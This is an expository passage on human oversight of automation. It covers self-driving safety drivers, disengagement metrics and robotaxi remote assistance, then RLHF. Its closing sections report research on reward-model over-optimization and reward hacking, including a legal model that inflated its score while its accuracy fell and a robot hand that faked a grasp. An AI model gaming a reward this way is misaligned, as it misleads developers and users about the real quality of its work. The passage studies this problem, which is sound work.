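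Complacency is only part of the explanation, because streaming a show is a deliberate choice. But that choice is much more tempting in a car that seems not to need its driver, and a company that expects complacency can monitor drivers for it. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift, and installed a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

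Even a willing driver needs time to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies, most of which measured the time from a request or a hazard to the driver's first action. The average was about 2.7 seconds. At 45 mph a car covers 20 metres a second, so it travels 54 metres before the average driver acts. Stopping with full braking takes roughly another 22 metres on the road in Tempe, for a total of 76. Uber's car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg. If the driver had been prompted at that moment and had braked fully after 2.7 seconds, the car would have slowed a great deal but not quite stopped in time.

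*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they could hear or feel the alert, and when they had already practised a takeover. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something else. The operator in Tempe had responded within 3 seconds to an alert earlier in the trip, but the alert before the crash sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which might still have been too late for her to respond, but Volvo's automatic braking didn't require a response from the driver.

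Real drivers probably perform worse than these averages suggest. Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the same team, point out in their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* that participants knew they were in an experiment and that some took much longer than the average. Collisions tend to involve people who are slow to respond. The studies also measured how soon people acted, but a driver who reacts quickly can still do the wrong thing.

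### Who takes the blame

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate the car's backup driver further, Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work phone on her knee while a show played on her own phone. They argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone, and the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

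In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the technology and the company behind it, although the person may have had very little control over what happened.

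The Tempe case fits the description only in part, because the operator had control over the car and could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But she had no say in the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the empty passenger seat. The people responsible for those decisions could have fixed them in advance, and none of them faced charges.

Test cars still needed safety drivers in 2018, because without them the same software would have driven with nobody to correct it. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if each trip covered the whole loop, and operators said they routinely met jaywalkers there. The software was poorly equipped to handle jaywalkers, so operators presumably prevented some collisions, though nobody has published a count.

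Uber's self-driving fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something only twice. In one case, the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked one, so an override can also cause damage. We can't tell from these figures how much of the good record was due to the software and how much to the operators, which anyone who wants to remove the operators would need to know.

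### Why counting takeovers misleads

Counting how often people had to take over is a natural way to measure how much self-driving cars still need a driver. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars there to report their disengagements, the times when self-driving mode ended because the technology failed or the driver had to take control for safety. Dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements gives a figure that makes it easy to rank companies.

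A company with fewer disengagements per mile may not have the better system, because it may have driven on easier streets. Suppose one company drives 10,000 miles in a quiet suburb with 2 disengagements, and another drives 10,000 miles in a city centre with 20. The first averages 5,000 miles per disengagement and the second 500, but the first might well do worse if both drove on the same streets.

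The number of takeovers also depends on the instructions a company gives its drivers. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. This rule reduces the number of takeovers but makes each one more dangerous. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more takeovers, even though its testing is safer.

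A count of takeovers also gives every event the same weight. During the trip in which the car killed Herzberg, self-driving mode ended twice. The first time, the car gave a warning and the operator took the wheel without trouble. The second time, the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. A takeover rate would count both equally, and a crash record that listed only who was driving at impact would attribute the collision to a human driver.

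Crash statistics therefore need a time window for counting crashes that happen after a driver switches off the software. According to Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026), Tesla uses a five-second window in its safety calculations, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A crash ten seconds after the driver switches off the software would fall inside the federal window but outside Tesla's. Neither choice is obviously right, since a driver can cause a crash unaided within 30 seconds, but a shorter window makes the software look better because it leaves out more crashes.

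A company could produce a more useful measure by replaying each takeover in its simulator and estimating whether the car would have hit something if the person had done nothing. It could then report these avoided collisions per mile for each type of road. The estimates would still depend on the company's own simulator, so outsiders would need to see how the simulator works.

### Cars whose owners must supervise

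Millions of ordinary drivers now do something like a safety driver's job. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software can steer, brake and accelerate, but in privately owned cars the driver must actively supervise it. Owners do this without the three weeks of training that Uber gave its safety drivers, and they usually have their phones within reach.

NTSB investigators found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation were among the causes of two crashes of partially automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018. A car's owner can be blamed for a crash, as Uber's operator was. After a Tesla on Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, ran a red light in California and killed two people, prosecutors charged its driver with manslaughter.

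The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had several investigations of Tesla's supervised software open in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026). One concerns crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare, including a crash that involved a pedestrian. An open investigation does not establish a defect. Low sun can dazzle the supervising owner as well as the cameras, so the owner is a poor backup in conditions where the software may need one.

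In June 2026 Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims that its software is safer than human drivers. Tesla's finance chief had reportedly called a car using it "10x safer", and Elon Musk had presented a chart showing 85 per cent fewer crashes. The senators objected that Tesla compared different kinds of crashes, and its new cars with a national fleet that includes many old ones.

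Crash figures from cars with a person supervising are a poor basis for justifying a driverless car, because they measure the software and the person together. If drivers prevent nine out of ten crashes that the software would otherwise cause, the combined record can be excellent even though the software alone would be dangerous.

### Tesla removes the person

Tesla's taxi service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025 with safety drivers aboard. *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them by 20 August 2026. ABC News reported that Tesla had more than 200 unsupervised taxis in Texas and Florida in early September, while its competitor Waymo had more than 4,000 in 14 cities.

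Those Tesla taxis still had steering wheels and brake pedals. The dozens of Cybercabs that Tesla put on the streets of Austin on 3 September have neither, so a passenger who sees a pedestrian ahead cannot steer or brake. In an emergency the car depends on its own software and whatever help remote staff can give.

NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the audit examines how far Tesla based its certification on deciding that certain safety standards don't apply to the Cybercab, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). One standard requires a foot control for the brakes. Amazon's Zoox, which also builds driverless taxis, had taken the slower route of petitioning NHTSA and won approval in July, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026). NHTSA is rewriting several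 of these standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but the old ones apply until it finishes, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reported.

The audit may settle whether the Cybercab is legal, but not whether it drives well. A car that drives excellently could fail because it lacks a brake pedal, while one that meets every equipment standard could still fail to detect a pedestrian.

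There is little evidence on how well Tesla's cars drive unsupervised. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Tesla's fleet had driven one million unsupervised miles by September, while Waymo had a lead of 200 million. Unlike the figures for supervised cars, these miles test the software without a person in the driver's seat. But the cars could drive them only after the safety drivers were removed, so these miles can't have been the original reason for removing the drivers.

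A million miles is also far too few to judge a fleet's death rate. American roads have a little more than one death per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n deaths per mile. For a million miles, that limit is 3 deaths per million miles, or nearly 300 times the national rate. To show that it was no deadlier than average, a fleet would have to drive almost 300 million miles without a death. Minor crashes are more frequent, so their rates could be compared after fewer miles if companies counted them in the same way and published them with the miles driven.

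Federal rules require companies to report little of this. Markey has introduced a bill that would make them report their miles, unplanned stops and injuries. Tesla has not published the most relevant figure for Austin, which is how often safety drivers had to prevent a crash in the months before the company removed them.

NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer questions about the Cybercab under oath, with up to $139 million at stake (Lambert, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, 2026). Tesla's public reply to the 21 requests was a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential (Rivers, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026). By mid-November, Tesla was offering the car for sale to "select customers" (Digital Journal, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026).

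## Driverless taxis that ask remote staff for advice

When a driverless taxi's software encounters something unclear, it can send a question to a person in an office, who may be in another country. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the person gives advice while the vehicle keeps control of the driving. The job is more like that of the bank's operators than that of a safety driver, because the software selects which cases the person sees.

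In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, all answered by letter.

### One request from a Waymo car

Suppose a delivery van is blocking a Waymo taxi's lane and the software can't determine whether the van is about to move. The software sends a question with views from the car's cameras, and Waymo's system passes it to an available remote agent certified for that type of request. The agent looks at the scene and suggests a path around the van. The software checks the path against what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. The agent's next question may come from a different car.

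All this takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter. Some questions are simpler, such as whether a passenger has left the car or the seats are clean. In one case Waymo describes, a car did not take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent suggested rejoining the traffic, and the car did so.

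Waymo also told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their questions before an agent answers, which means the agent's work has no effect in those cases.

Remote agents largely avoid the problem Bainbridge described, since they answer questions instead of watching an uneventful road. But they see each scene only briefly and usually haven't seen what led up to it.

### Advice and remote driving

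Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that it lets remote staff drive. Its operators may take direct control as a last resort, for example to move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, agents had used it only in training.

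The table combines the companies' letters with delay figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on those letters by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote staff's office.

| Company | Can staff drive remotely? | Where they work | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
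| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100 to 140 |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 to the office, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from US offices, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 at worst |

The delay matters much more to a remote driver than to an adviser. A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to travel back. With Waymo's delays, that would take 0.3 seconds from an American office and 0.5 seconds from the Philippines. In those times, a car travels 1.3 and 2.2 metres at 10 mph, or 6 and 10 metres at 45 mph. The driver's reaction time adds to these distances. When an adviser suggests a path to a stationary car, a half-second delay matters little, as long as the car checks that the path is still clear.

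### Forty-three cars for each agent

In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company stated that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. Its 3,000 vehicles were driving over four million miles a week. That works out at

3,000 / 70 ≈ 43 cars per agent,

4,000,000 miles / 168 hours / 70 agents ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour.

These figures imply a limit on how often the agents can help. If each request takes one minute of an agent's time, an agent can handle at most 60 an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles the cars drive. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, so its cars drove roughly ten miles per ride, including the miles between passengers. That makes the limit just under two requests per ride. If a request takes only 15 seconds, the limit rises to about seven per ride.

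So 70 people can't be secretly driving 3,000 cars, but the figures don't show how often agents help. They could be helping several times on every ride or hardly ever.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies", and May Mobility called its figures confidential and potentially misleading because companies measure them differently. Waymo considered the number of requests a trade secret and "not material", since its cars resolve most questions themselves. That is a good reason not to rely on the number alone, but Waymo also withheld the proportion of requests that led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan, which Markey had asked for.

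Markey's office argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The kind of help also matters, so a useful disclosure would count help with driving, such as choosing a path through roadworks, separately from help unrelated to driving, such as confirming that a seat is clean.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes the software first asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new.

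According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, remote agents fell behind, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, but only 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at any point between noon and 11 pm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have counted stops as cars when it reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Some of the cars were caught in ordinary congestion rather than stopped at dark traffic lights. In more than 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The remaining cases match SFCTA's count of at least 63 cars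 that people had to retrieve.

The consequences were serious even with the smaller number. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or the timeline, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed both three weeks later, but the number of agents on duty that evening is still unknown.

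The blackout also makes it harder to say that remote staff only give advice. The agents never steered, but Waymo told the commission that cars that send such a request wait until an agent has dealt with it. At those junctions, the agent was therefore a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

### Why enough staff on a normal day is too few in a blackout

A simple queue model shows how this can happen. The 3,000 cars and 70 agents are Waymo's figures, and the other numbers are assumptions.

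Suppose each car sends one request an hour, at random, and an agent needs a minute on average to answer it. That makes 50 requests a minute, so about 50 of the 70 agents are busy at any time. When requests are independent, the number in progress typically varies by about the square root of its average, here about 7. The 20 spare agents cover almost three times that variation. By the standard formula for such queues, only about one request in 200 has to wait.

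If requests are independent, a larger fleet also needs fewer agents per car. With 6,000 cars, an average of 100 requests would be in progress, with a typical variation of 10. A company could keep the same margin with about 128 agents instead of 140.

Now let the power fail, so that 600 of the 3,000 cars stop at dark lights and ask for confirmation in the same minute. The other 2,400 cars still send 40 requests a minute. If agents answer those first, 30 agents are left for the 600 waiting cars, and they need

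600 / 30 = 20 minutes

to get through them. The average car waits about ten minutes.

If each car reaches another dark traffic light three minutes after getting an answer and asks for help every time, the queue never clears. Each car then spends 16 minutes waiting, one with an agent and three driving, so it gets an answer once every 20 minutes. To keep up, the company would need about 150 agents for these cars and 40 for the rest, or 190 in total. The square-root rule doesn't help, because one event caused all the requests.

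Reducing the number of requests would be cheaper than hiring 120 more people for a rare blackout. If the 600 cars requested advice at only one in ten dark traffic lights, they would send about 20 requests a minute, which the 30 available agents could handle.

Waymo chose this kind of solution. Its staff can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for help less often. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* quotes a Waymo manager as saying that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and takes taxis out of service if necessary, which also reduces demand.

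Waymo's solution gives the software more responsibility when the streets are most chaotic, so its safety depends on how well the cars can cross dark junctions without help. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its account of the outage, that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it did not say how many of those crossings an agent had confirmed.

In real traffic, unlike in the simple queue, robotaxis can block one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed this in pictures of the blackout. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may answer a car that can't move until the car in front gets its own answer. Smith suspected that companies lack good systems for sorting requests when there are too many, and that this could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

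Smith also questioned whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for advice should count as Level 4, since a Level 4 system is supposed to reach a safe condition without a person's help. Aurora told Markey that its trucks would reach a safe condition on their own, for example by pulling off the motorway if nobody responded.

### Rules after the blackout

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Two months earlier, law professor Matthew Wansley had proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. A simulation with hundreds of simultaneous requests for help might have exposed the problem before the blackout.

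California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) called them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless cars in 2018. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet when safety requires it.

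Two of the rules concern emergencies. When officials close off an area, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, as Automotive Fleet reported. It must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. Officials in San Francisco complained that Waymo had once taken almost an hour to respond. The two-minute rule won't achieve much if a car is stuck behind another one that is waiting for advice.

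Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. The US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the department was also working on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road.

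### A wrong answer in Austin

In San Francisco the answers came too late. In Austin, Texas, a car got one quickly, but it was wrong.

Waymo already had a problem with school buses there. Texas drivers must stop for a bus that is picking up or dropping off pupils with its signals on. Waymo's cars stopped but sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by mid-November 2025 and filed a recall in December.

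NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January 2026. At about 7.55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. After three other vehicles passed the bus, the Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo car was the sixth to pass the bus, and there was no crash.

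The software had done better than the other drivers until the agent answered. We don't know whether the software would have kept waiting without an answer. The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no, and its investigation was still open when it published this account.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office argued that this incident casts doubt on the claim. The doubt is reasonable, but it applies more to some kinds of advice than others. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist, because its sensors detect the cyclist. The software would find it much harder to reject a wrong answer about the bus's signals, since it asked because it was unsure about them. If no child is in the road at that moment, the sensors may detect no hazard, even though driving on is illegal and dangerous.

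The two mistakes also have very different consequences. A wrong "Yes" makes the car wait a little longer, but a wrong "No" could lead it to hit a child. The reasoning the bank applied to cheques would justify getting a second opinion before the car acts on a "No". If two agents were each wrong once in 100 times, independently, both would be wrong once in 10,000. But a poor camera view could mislead both, so the real benefit would be smaller.

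### Staff abroad

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and no other company in Markey's inquiry uses staff abroad. The agents there need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office objected that road rules differ between countries and that distance adds delay, and it asked whether either had contributed to the mistake in Austin.

The NTSB's account makes both explanations unlikely. The agent was in Michigan, and the bus had its stop arms out before the question and after the answer, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same thing. The extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines is also small in an exchange that takes several seconds. Markey's office acknowledged that nobody has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The 300-millisecond danger point in the research it cited is for remote driving.

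Waymo replied that it teaches overseas agents local road rules, retrains all agents every six months and keeps the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, in the United States. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide. The audit came before the blackout and the Austin incident. After publishing the report, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and began work on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

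### What the crash figures cover

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 school bus safety violations and Atlanta's schools six. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished updating the software. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street.

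Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but violations can go unnoticed or unticketed. It is also unclear how many of the 25 violations involved a remote agent. If most of them did, a software update could have fixed the problem only by changing when the cars ask for advice or how they treat the answer.

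Waymo's overall crash record looks much better. The company told Markey that in its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. These are Waymo's own figures, but they don't have the main weakness of Tesla's supervised record, because nobody in the car was preventing crashes.

The figures don't show how much remote staff contribute to safety. Waymo wrote that its agents don't help cars avoid collisions in real time, since the software has to brake or swerve long before a person could answer. The agents are more likely to affect how often cars block roads or break traffic rules. A crash rate would not include the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin or an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late.

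NHTSA has another open investigation, this one into a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California.

### Whether the cars learn to ask less

An agent's answer could also serve as a training label, such as "No" for a picture of a bus or a suggested path for a difficult street. Of the seven companies, only Motional clearly described using answers this way. It told Markey that the paths its staff have reviewed "can become high-confidence training data", and it hopes this will reduce the need for help. Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product but did not mention training a model on them. Waymo logs every interaction but did not tell Markey whether it retrains on the answers.

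Retraining on the staff's answers would require checking them first. Without a check, the answer from Michigan would teach the model that a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms has no active signals. Answers to requests also leave out cases in which the software was confident and wrong, as with the cheques. Before the recall, the cars that moved off too early may not have sent a request.

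The evidence that cars need less help over time is limited. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by early 2026. This suggests that its cars became better at getting around obstacles, but the share would also fall if other requests increased. For example, 90 obstacle requests would make up 90 per cent of the total if there were 10 other requests, but only 6 per cent if there were 1,410.

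Waymo wrote that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gave no numbers. Even a published decline would be hard to interpret, because a company can also reduce requests by programming its cars to send fewer of them, as Waymo did for dark traffic lights after the blackout. That change may well be sensible, but it lowers the request rate whether or not the cars have become better at recognising when it is safe to cross.

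The rate at which cars ask for help will affect how many agents Waymo needs. Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that the company plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. At February's ratio of agents to cars, that would take about 470 agents on duty at any time, or half as many if each car asked half as often. Neither figure includes spare staff for a blackout.

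## Chatbots and people as a temporary training source

No person checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. During training, however, people judged thousands of its earlier answers, and those judgements still influence what it writes. These people were a temporary training source, like the person whose interventions trained the blocker in the Atari games.

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks such as writing a summary, where most people can tell which of two attempts is better but nobody can write a formula for quality.

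### From comparisons to a chatbot

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text from the internet. It writes fluently, but it may follow a question with another question, because web pages often do. People therefore write examples of good answers, and the developers train the model to copy them.

Next, the model writes several answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one. Suppose a user asks why their bread is dense, and the model writes two answers. One says the dough probably didn't rise long enough and explains how to check, while the other is a page of general baking advice. The person picks the first. The developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number that scores the answer.

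The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, turns two scores into a prediction of the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, the chance that the person prefers A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 95 per cent if A scores 3 points higher. Training minimises −log P for the answer that the person chose. This loss is 0.31 if the reward model scored that answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below, in which case training changes the scores more.

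No person takes part in the last step. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning program makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the chatbot from drifting too far from the model that copied people's examples, the program subtracts a penalty from each score:

β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability).

If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3 points.

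### InstructGPT

OpenAI used this method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors supplied the judgements. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 requests. For another 33,000, contractors ranked four to nine answers per request, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons each time. The 31,000 requests in the last step had no human labels.

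Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable settings) to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required using only the information supplied, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. These models are long out of date, but the comparison shows how much a small group of people could change a model's behaviour without supervising it afterwards.

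People who had supplied no training data liked the answers about as much as those who had, so the model had not just learned its trainers' tastes. But the contractors agreed with each other on only 72.6 per cent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained the model on the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, not on human values in general.

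Even that group's instructions changed, from putting helpfulness to the user first during training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor can follow a new instruction the same day, but a reward model keeps scoring by the old one until somebody collects new comparisons and retrains it.

### When the score rises and quality falls

The reward model is a fixed estimate of how people would have judged an answer. It is most reliable on answers like those people compared, but training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, including answers that nobody compared.

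*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that can give only three answers to a question. The third is the worst and very rare, but it has a feature that the reward model overrates. The original probabilities and qualities in the table come from that example, while the scores are assumptions. The last two columns show how often the fully trained chatbot would give each answer under a strong and a weak penalty for drifting.

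| Answer | Real quality | Score | Before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.58 | 49% | 81% | 6% |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.40 | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 6% | 94% |
| Average quality | | | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Training does what the developers wanted when the penalty is strong. With the weak penalty, the chatbot nearly always gives the worst answer, even though its average score is higher than ever. Researchers call this over-optimization.

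Measuring the effect with real people would take an enormous number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used these to train smaller reward models, the largest with half as many parameters. They then optimized a chatbot against each smaller model and checked the results with the large one. The large model's score, which they treated as the measure of real quality, rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

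One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Real quality followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones. (More exactly, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.) With a = 1 and b = 0.25, to take convenient numbers, quality peaks at 1 point when the program picks from about 150 answers. Picking from 60,000 brings it down to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what they later found at 60,000.

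Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is real quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then 1 point better on average, so choosing higher scores still helps, but by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may give higher scores for length itself, and the chatbot keeps writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. A car that has drifted towards the verge has the same problem, because its training data didn't include that position.

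In their experiments, bigger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. The penalty for drifting did no more than stopping training early would have, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

For the car, DAgger's remedy was to have a person label the situations that the policy itself reached. The equivalent here is to collect new comparisons of the current chatbot's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, that splitting the training into k such rounds would add b × d × ln k to real quality, where b comes from a similar formula for reinforcement learning. If b × d is 1, two rounds add 0.69 points and four add 1.39, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that updated human feedback slows over-optimization but helps less each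 time.

The experiment counted the large model's labels as correct by definition, so it leaves out the errors people sometimes make by preferring an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More comparisons from the same people would only have made the false grasp more convincing.

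### How far the problem extends

Some later methods train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found much the same rise and fall.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal questions improved its automatic score from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger test of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes.

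A reward model's errors do damage when they favour particular kinds of answers, but a model that gives every answer 5 points too many still ranks them perfectly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, pushing harder for a higher score either always helps, always hurts, or switches from one to the other exactly once. Developers would like to stop at the turning point, but they can't find it by watching the score.

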